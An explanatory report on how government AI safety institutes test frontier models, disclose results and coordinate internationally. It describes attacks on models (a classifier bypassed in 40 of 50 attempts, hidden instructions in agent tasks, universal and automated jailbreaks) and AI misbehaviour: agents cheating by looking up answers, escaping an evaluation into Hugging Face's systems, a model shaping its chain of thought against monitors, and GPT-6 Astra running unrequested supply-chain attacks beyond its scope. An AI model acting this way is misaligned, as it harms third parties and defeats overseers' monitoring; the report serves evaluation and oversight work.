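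Contamination could explain this pattern, but DeepSeek V4 may instead be weaker at these kinds of tasks. Opus 4.6 also led by 14 points on a cyber benchmark that CAISI did not list as held out, although DeepSeek's score there was partly an estimate. Comparing scores on the public and private parts of the same benchmark, as ISED recommends, would help to separate the two explanations.

Published answers can also spoil a test while it is running, because an agent with internet access may look them up. For this reason, a draft guide from CAISI treats the decision to allow such access as particularly consequential, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026). CAISI found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and it built software to search its old test transcripts for cases of cheating.

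None of these reasons covers a government instruction to stop publishing, such as the one administration officials reportedly gave CAISI in June 2026.

### One finding, three audiences

ISED recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments and other institutes, and developers. For example, an institute might test a classifier meant to block questions about making biological weapons and find that a certain way of framing a request gets past it in 40 of 50 attempts.

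The developer needs the most detail about the attack. The institute would send it the exact prompts and the model's answers, version and settings, so that its engineers can reproduce and fix the failure. But the institute has a reason to withhold its full set of biology questions, because the developer does not need them all and is the one party that could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

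A trusted government body would learn how serious the weakness is, what general type of technique exposed it, and whether other models might share it. Another institute that wanted to try the attack on a different model could receive the prompts through a secure channel, but a ministry that only has to decide how concerned to be would not need them.

The public would learn from the report that the institute tested this version of the model, that it got past the biology safeguard in 40 of 50 attempts, and how it put together and checked its requests. The report should also explain what the test did not cover and whether the developer has since fixed the problem. The report would leave out the prompts, the model's answers and probably the type of technique.

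When to publish is a harder question, and ISED sets no timetable. If the institute publishes before the developer has fixed the classifier, it alerts attackers that a weakness exists. If it waits, people keep using the model unaware of the weakness, and outsiders cannot tell whether the institute found nothing or is waiting for a fix.

### Sharing with other governments

The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes may not all trust each other equally. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs*, Lara Thurnherr (2025), a researcher at King's College London, proposed that the two institutes judge each kind of information by two risks. Sharing it might reveal a company's sensitive or proprietary information, and a leak might help others build more capable models or endanger national security. Under her proposal, the institutes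 would share information that carries neither risk and withhold from the full Network anything that clearly carries either, though they might still tell a close ally. They would decide unclear cases individually.

| Decision | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software such as Inspect; definitions of an AI incident |
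| Decide case by case | Preliminary research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; test results once the model is on the market |
| Do not share with the whole Network | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other trade secrets; reports on cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr sees good reasons for the British and American institutes to share a lot. Common standards would spare their companies different countries' conflicting demands and give developers less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Better-informed partners could also take on some of the work. But developers can stop cooperating if an institute leaks their secrets. Deciding whether to share detailed methods is difficult because criminals could use the same techniques as testers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

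Thurnherr's proposal starts from the interests of two countries that host frontier developers. For a member that hosts none, pre-release results may be the most useful information, because a new model can reach its citizens on the same day as everyone else. Thurnherr would keep these results, among other things, from the Network. The member can test the model itself after release, but it would then want the detailed methods, which it might not get. Her caution is still reasonable while developers give access voluntarily, because if a leak led them to withdraw it, no institute would have early results to share.

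Whether a member counts as a host also depends on the model. Britain hosts a frontier developer, Google DeepMind, but it was a foreign government when UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before release. A technically strong institute can evidently get access to a foreign company's model without going through the Network. Such access may not be secure, though. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounted that the US government restricted two of Anthropic's newer models to citizens in June 2026. With Chinese open-weight models, all members are in much the same position. They don't risk losing a developer's cooperation, so they have much less reason to be cautious about sharing results.

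Thurnherr expected her categories to need frequent revision and wanted later work to divide them more finely. She noted that institutes with legal powers would depend less on companies' goodwill. The EU AI Office has such powers, but it must also follow EU confidentiality rules.

### Checking a test that outsiders cannot see

The main objection to selective disclosure is that outsiders cannot check a result if the method is secret. A hidden test may contain errors in the answer key, ambiguous questions or tasks that happen to suit one company's models. Other researchers regularly find such faults in public benchmarks, but only the institute can find them in a private one. Readers also cannot tell whether the institute is keeping the method secret to protect the public or its own reputation.

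Most outsiders could not inspect two of the benchmarks that CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 with American models: the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, which the US government built. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks in its results table, ARC-AGI-2 counted for 20% of the total and PortBench for 10%. CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which would rule out choosing those on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. These precautions are useful, but they do not show that the PortBench tasks are sound.

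The DeepSeek evaluation used held-out data, and NIST is extending the practice. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme runs volunteers' models on data that it does not release, with NIST acting as a neutral third party. This protects a test from contamination, but outsiders still have to trust whoever holds the data. They could judge the test better if the institute published a representative part of it and withheld the rest.

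Institutes also regularly publish metadata about their tests. CAISI disclosed that its cyber benchmark consists of 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. It described PortBench more briefly, as a test of moving command-line tools from one programming language to another, and planned to release a fuller description. Such details help readers decide whether a test is relevant but are little use for finding a wrong answer in it.

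Synthetic examples seem to be mostly a proposal so far. ISED mentions them only as a possibility, and CAISI's account of PortBench includes no sample task, real or invented. A few good examples would let an expert judge how difficult a test is, if the institute did not pick the most flattering ones.

ISED points readers to a report template from CAISI. A template makes omissions easier to see, because a missing model version or error margin leaves an empty field. It would also make reports from different institutes easier to compare. According to UK AISI, the Network's members have not agreed on how flexible templates should be, and ISED warns that rigid ones could encourage evaluators to game them. CAISI has also drafted broader guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a document with a section on analysing and reporting results.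 Templates and guidance cannot show whether the reported facts are true.

The best answer to the objection would be for another institute to replicate the results, since its team could examine the secret material without making it public. Something close to this has happened with GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. That is consistent with the lag of four to seven months reported in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which makes it less likely that either estimate is badly wrong. But each institute reported on its own set of evaluations, so the agreement does not confirm any particular score.

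The two institutes later evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that draws on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Neither government built the test, which removes one source of suspicion. But a joint evaluation is not an independent replication, because the partners may share the same mistakes. Thurnherr saw a similar danger in sharing too much. If institutes avoid all duplication, nobody may notice an error in a method they have all adopted.

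Software may eventually let outsiders run a secret test without seeing its contents. In March 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would work with OpenMined, which develops privacy software, on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's material. An outside researcher could then repeat a test and compare the scores, but someone trusted would still have to read the questions to judge whether they were any good.

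## How do institutes in different countries test models together?

An institute can check another's result only if both run the test in the same way, which is difficult even when the test is public. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same public set of school mathematics problems. Their first scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points, mostly because of the institutes' own software.

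The comparison was part of the first of three joint testing exercises that the Network has published. The members designed all three to improve their methods, not to rank models.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (cyber) |
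| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed: two for fraud and leaks, two for cyber |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hacking challenges | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking challenges |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK; Japan and Australia ran separate tests | Singapore, UK, EU AI Office, Australia, France, South Korea |

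### One model, three scores

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, experts from the three lead institutes met every week during the pilot. They tested an open-weight model from Meta on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of mathematics word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU covers 14 languages. The members knew GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they only wanted to try out the process.

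On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the differences to token limits and output parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. A crude program might, for example, reject "1,200 dollars" because it doesn't exactly match "1200". Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

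The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team wrote more prescriptive instructions, spent time refining them and let the model reason before answering.

These choices affect the F1 score, which combines precision (P, how much of the model's answer matches the reference answer) and recall (R, how much of the reference answer the model gave) using the formula 2PR ÷ (P + R). Suppose the reference answer is "King Olaf" and the model replies "probably King Olaf". Two of its three words match, so P is 2/3, R is 1, and the answer scores 0.8. An instruction to give only the name would raise the score to 1 without adding to the model's knowledge.

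The US obtained an F1 score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, although their error margins were only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Such margins don't account for how the evaluators wrote the prompt, so they can make a score look much more certain than it is. The American score is closer to what the model can do when someone puts effort into the prompt, and the British score is closer to what an ordinary request would produce. The members found it more informative to report the range of scores across different prompts.

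Only the US ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the American team had given it worked examples in English even for questions in other languages, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and that writing down the test plan in advance would help.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

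In the second exercise, the members tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes took 699 English prompts from three public datasets and translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking.

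Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third language model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people at the participating institutes graded the answers again in the languages they knew. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and could not enable harm. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

The human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, on average across languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half. On privacy, though, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. Vij and colleagues called the models A and B in the results, so readers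 cannot tell whether Mistral Large or Gemma 2 had the stronger safeguards.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These figures look fairly low until one considers how often the answers were acceptable. If the two averages are combined, human graders rejected about 21% of all answers, so a grader that simply accepted everything would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time. On the Japanese answers, the automated grader may have been only a little better than that. (The comparison is rough, because the share of unacceptable Japanese answers may have been above average.)

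The automated grader's most common mistake was accepting answers in which the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample needed and recommended consulting a lawyer. The automated grader classified this as a factual answer with a warning, but the human grader judged that so much detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

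Translation caused a different problem, because two institutes could correctly grade the same answer differently if they judged it by the standards of different countries. The Canadian institute had prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping with it would be legal there but could be illegal in a country with a longer copyright term.

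The UK led a separate cybersecurity strand, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It gave Mistral Large the 40 Cybench challenges in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, and ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times. Japan compared Cybench results in Japanese and English. The published summary contains no scores from these roughly 131,000 runs. Members reported that agreeing on prompts beforehand and using the same software, UK AISI's Inspect, made reviewing the results faster than in the pilot.

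### Agents with simulated tools

Nine of the ten members, all but the US, took part in the third exercise, which concerned AI agents. For the strand on fraud and leaks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues reported on 156 tasks in each of nine languages (*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). This exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents could use 132 simulated tools, such as file readers and payment functions, so no real money or data was at risk.

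Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the instruction and still complete the user's task. In a third group nobody intended harm, but the agent could cause it by mistake. The user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password, or to send information to one of several people with the same name.

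The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. Even the best result was lower than that of the weakest category in the previous exercise, which Seah and colleagues took as a tentative sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots. But an agent could also fail without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in an execution failure. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and Seah and colleagues recommended separate rates for each type of task, which would be easier to interpret.

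The simulated tools also affected the results. The agents tried to search a simulated copy of GitHub, a code-sharing site, with commands that work on the real site but failed on the copy. Occasionally an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. One agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, but advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is hard to know whether it would have done the same with a real application form.

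Translating the tasks was harder than before because the tools contain code. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked up the name, the tool could fail. An agent might then do worse in Telugu than in English for reasons unrelated to its safeguards or its command of Telugu. With 156 tasks per language, each run once, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, so small gaps between languages mean very little.

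The automated graders were less reliable than in the second exercise. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task. The agents passed only about 35% of tasks, so a grader that failed every task would have disagreed with the human graders about 35% of the time. In the worst languages, the automated graders did no better than that. They were usually too lenient. For example, both treated a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, they were stricter than the human graders. Because the errors vary by language in both size and direction, an institute that relied on automated grading alone could report that an agent is safer in one language than in another when it isn't.

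### Which settings matter

In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time to find out which settings evaluators need to agree on.

One of these settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of the next token is. An agent makes many such choices in a single attempt. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the odds favour one by 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the odds are 4^(1/T) to 1. The model would choose the more likely token about 93% of the time at 0.55, the lowest temperature in the cyber tests, and about 77% of the time at 1.15, the highest.

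One model did clearly worse at high temperatures, but the other did not. Seah and colleagues suggested this was because the second model's settings already excluded the least likely tokens. In the fraud strand, South Korea tested a third model at eleven temperatures and found no significant effect.

Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools also made no significant difference in the cyber tests. The choice of benchmark mattered most. But in the pilot, which used a different model and task, different instructions may have accounted for much of a gap of more than nine points. Evaluators probably can't draw up a fixed list of settings that are safe to ignore.

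Another result may already be out of date. For both models, extra tokens brought little benefit beyond one million. One of them ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit of 2.5 million hardly improved its success rate. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on UK AISI's cyber range. An evaluator who had treated the 2025 finding as a general rule would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview.

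The advice on repeated attempts may stay useful for longer. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. On about half of the 79 InterCode tasks (39 for one model and 45 for the other), ten attempts produced both successes and failures, which a single attempt could not have shown.

### What the members have agreed

The exercises gave governments fairly little useful information about AI models. The models often weren't named, and most results came from a single run. The exercises were valuable mainly for what they taught the institutes about testing. If one institute reports a score nine points lower than another's, a minister needs to know whether the model has changed or only the prompt. Until the institutes have common methods, they can't rely on each other's results or divide the work. The Network can also produce a common method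 without legal powers or a developer's permission.

In February 2026 UK AISI published eight areas of consensus, which members had discussed in San Diego the previous December. Several address problems found in the exercises. Members agreed that evaluators should decide on a test's purpose before designing it, and then measure either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Had they done this, the pilot teams would have known which SQuAD2.0 prompt to choose. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, for instance by reading transcripts, which is how the pilot teams found the cause of Singapore's low score. They should estimate uncertainty, make test conditions resemble real use, and consider different languages and cultures. They should describe each evaluation separately, make their methods replicable, and present the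 main findings in terms non-specialists can understand.

These eight principles are sensible but general, so an evaluator could follow them all and still have to guess how many attempts to run. The members also left some larger questions open, such as which tests to put first when money and staff are short, and whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. They did not know how best to test a complete AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone.

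More specific advice followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference. The Network completed its first best practice document at the same time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models. Its four parts cover how to define an objective and choose benchmarks for it, how to keep model settings and scoring comparable, how to improve elicitation step by step, and how to run a test, keep logs and find errors.

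The Network took 20 months to get from the pilot to this document, which deals mainly with the kind of problem the pilot exposed. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards and agents, the main subjects of the second and third exercises. Members plan to work on agents next. To find out whether the existing guidance works, they could repeat the pilot with each institute following the document on its own, then see how close their first scores are.

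Individual members have also written about the open questions. For testing whole systems, Singapore's institute recommended realistic test environments and measures that cover both the result and how an agent reaches it. On setting priorities, INESIA, the French institute, advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something.

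### Who ran the tests

Taking part in an exercise can mean anything from designing it to checking translations. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published documents to work out what each institute had done. They compiled 29 records, one for each member in each exercise it took part in. Seven contain no specific role, because the Network's report on the pilot names only the three leads and mentions "input" from other members. The table groups the members by the number of exercises in which they had each kind of role.

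| Role | In all three exercises | In two | In one | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded role | Singapore, UK | The other eight members | – | – |
| Led the exercise or a strand of it | Singapore, UK | – | US, Japan | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office, Canada, Kenya |
| Ran models | Singapore, UK | Australia | US, Japan, France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Canada, Kenya |
| Led or designed new parts | Singapore, UK | Australia, France | US, Japan, South Korea, Kenya | EU AI Office, Canada |

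The lead institutes also ran models in every exercise. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and provided the scoring framework. Three other non-lead institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise and also ran models.

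Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give an institute the authority to evaluate independently. Public records do not show whether Kenya could have repeated the test on its own or had any right to continue it after the exercise ended. Adan and colleagues also note that automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little control over the grading tools. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya is its only African member. But Canada's record is similar to Kenya's, so national income cannot be the whole explanation.

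The records may not show every institute that ran models, since reports tend to describe the leads' work more fully. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise in language work. The records also cannot show whether the division of roles caused the poor grading in some languages.

Official accounts do not always agree on the roles either. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan as a third leader of the exercise on agents, but Seah and colleagues named only Singapore and the UK. Adan and colleagues classed Japan as a contributor with no recorded model runs. If the Australian account is right, one of the lead institutes has no documented model runs.

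Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. This would spread expertise and might expose faults in a grader sooner, but it would also bring back the problem from the pilot, because each additional laboratory introduces its own settings and software. If one institute runs everything, the results are more consistent, but any mistake it makes will affect every result. A reasonable compromise would be for the lead institute to run the full test and others to repeat parts of it, as Australia and Japan did in the second exercise.

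### The American role

The US was one of the three leads in the pilot, contributed only to the analysis of the cyber results in the second exercise, and was absent from the third. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, described this as a withdrawal from joint testing that had made the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". The remark is part of a broader assessment of UK AISI, which Rost rated on criteria from political theory. He acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably reach different ratings.

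The loss certainly matters, because the US is home to several of the leading developers and its institute had done the most elaborate prompt engineering in the pilot and all of the multilingual testing. But the US did not leave the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed it as present at the Network directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, the month the exercise without it was published. (Kenya, which had contributed tasks to that exercise, was not on the list.) The third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, and the Network intends its best practice document to complement CAISI's guidance on benchmark tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still counted the US as a member.

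The members have continued to meet and have produced more detailed guidance than they had in 2024, so "nominal" is too strong a word for their coordination as a whole. It fits joint testing better, mainly because no member has taken part in a published Network test since July 2025, and less because of the American absence. Adan and colleagues looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none. CAISI and UK AISI did evaluate Kimi K3 together in 2026, so the US has not given up joint testing altogether. But those two institutes are among the best able to test a model on their own, and the other eight members had no part in the work.

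## How do the institutes' findings relate to the developers' own evaluations?

A developer has usually run its own tests by the time an institute receives a model for pre-deployment testing, so the public may get two accounts of the same model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was better at staying within its authorised scope than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, UK AISI published a test in which Astra went outside its scope and completed a simulated attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings may well be right, because the tests measured different things.

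### From agreement to publication

A voluntary test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer, and UK AISI has announced several. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing voluntary collaboration, and that December it expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a memorandum of understanding on research. A partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards and research on society's resilience to AI. The British and American institutes' April 2024 agreement also covers sharing access to models.

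To judge the results, a reader needs to know how long the evaluators get, whether the developer can ask for changes, and whether the institute may publish if the developer objects. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant outsiders non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. They were describing outside assessors in general, and a government institute may be able to negotiate better terms than a small research group. When the contracts aren't public, the best evidence about who can publish is what has been published and when.

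After the agreement, the developer supplies a version of the model. Evaluators of the same model can get quite different access, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. UK AISI could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, received a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and two versions with safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought but not GPT-5.6 Sol's. It therefore had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 to find out whether Astra was more aware of being tested than earlier models.

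Access without safeguards also puts people outside the test at risk. In July 2026 AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August UK AISI reported an incident of its own, which happened after it had given agents live internet access. That month OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, and to recommend security controls to its outside testers. On 1 October UK AISI described changes to its security and acknowledged that work remained.

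Outside evaluators often have little time. UK AISI had limited time with Astra and could not complete the agent tests in one part of its evaluation. Apollo had three days in total, and had high-throughput access to a version with a visible chain of thought for only two of them. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours on the cyber range that UK AISI used for its December results, so an evaluator with three days could not have finished two such runs back to back. Running many copies at once helps, but evaluators still have little time to read the transcripts and change the test in response.

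The evaluators then report to the developer, who may be able to fix what they found. Some problems look easy to fix, such as missing reasoning summaries. UK AISI noticed that up to 80% of these were missing when it ran long simulated cyber tasks through the ordinary user interface for software, and warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions is harder to correct quickly because it comes from training. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitoring system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions during customer use and can pause its work. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

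Publication is the last step, and the institute and the developer may publish separately. OpenAI included a summary of UK AISI's findings in the system card on 3 September, the day it released Astra. UK AISI's post followed 25 days later. The gap was four weeks for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. For a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, it was about two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. In all three cases, people deciding on release day whether to use the model had, at most, the developer's account of the institute's findings.

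Developers do not control all publication of the institutes' findings. In November 2025, UK AISI published insights on its own site from tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Other results may never be published. In the system card's chapters on Astra, OpenAI described UK AISI's work but no test by CAISI. CAISI may still have tested the model without any public record, since it no longer publishes its assessments and a developer can leave a test out of its card.

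### What a government evaluator can add

Outside evaluators can check developers' claims. OpenAI reported that Astra had become better at controlling its chain of thought. This is bad for safety, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can shape what it writes there. UK AISI tested the claim by giving models constraints on how to reason. Astra followed them in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

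UK AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and said it had not tested whether the model evades monitors. OpenAI cited the result in its own discussion of why Astra is harder to oversee. The government's test therefore supported an unflattering claim that OpenAI made about its own model, whereas CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 contradicted the developer's more flattering results.

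Governments can also run tests that a developer could not easily run itself. The clearest case would be a test that depends on classified knowledge, for example about weapons, which a state will not give to a company, but such a test is unlikely to produce a detailed public report. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a less secret example, UK AISI's cyber range Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review its security design. A developer could also hire SpecterOps, but it cannot count on help from a national cyber agency.

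GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected part of this network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had not planted a route for the attack and gave the models only a goal. In September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal, which is close to what UK AISI observed.

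UK AISI's result on Zero Energy supports OpenAI's classification for a protected network that nobody is watching, but it is weaker evidence about an organisation with a capable security team. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human or AI defenders. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features, and a mistake in the router settings gave the models a better starting position than it intended. When the security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, the model succeeded on 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

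An institute is also better placed to compare rival companies' models, because each developer can give the institute access that it would not give a competitor. UK AISI's August incident was discovered during an exercise that ran seven models on the same two cyber ranges. According to OpenAI, UK AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out two of the unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 reportedly carried out all the others, so the remaining five models carried out none.

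Institutes attack safeguards to find out how much effort it takes to defeat them. UK AISI's experts look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. Every system that UK AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

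Hours of expert work are a useful measure of a safeguard's strength only while breaking it requires experts. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer's safeguards could therefore become easier to break even if they take human experts longer to defeat.

Developers also test their safeguards, and the results depend on what they let the testers see. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found some that produced help with developing cyber-attacks, and the company added mitigations. Its internal testers had an easier task because they could often read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which ordinary users cannot. A jailbreak they found may therefore be out of reach for most criminals,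 but the outside teams' results clearly did not show that there were no jailbreaks to find.

### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI designed its new test of Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects. Each run simulated a difficult cyber evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach a real system. UK AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack without being asked. Such an attack reaches a target by tampering with software that other people rely on.

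According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. UK AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity.

OpenAI ran several of its own tests on whether models respect limits. In one, it gave the models extremely hard hacking challenges and planted an easier, unauthorised target (a "honeypot") nearby. In another, the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message while doing office work. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents, let each model continue from the same point, and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. The table shows these results beside UK AISI's.

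| What the test counted | Evaluator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed supply-chain attacks (post of 28 September) | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacks outside the scope, with no rule about internet access (system card) | UK AISI | – | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Attacks outside the scope, with a more explicit rule (system card) | UK AISI | – | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Attacks on a planted, unauthorised target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
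| Attempts to get round a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to get round a decision by an automated reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour on replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than Sol in all of OpenAI's tests but worse in UK AISI's. The classifiers do not explain the difference, because OpenAI also ran its tests of warnings, the automated reviewer and the planted target without the released product's safeguards. These rates do not estimate how often Astra misbehaves for customers.

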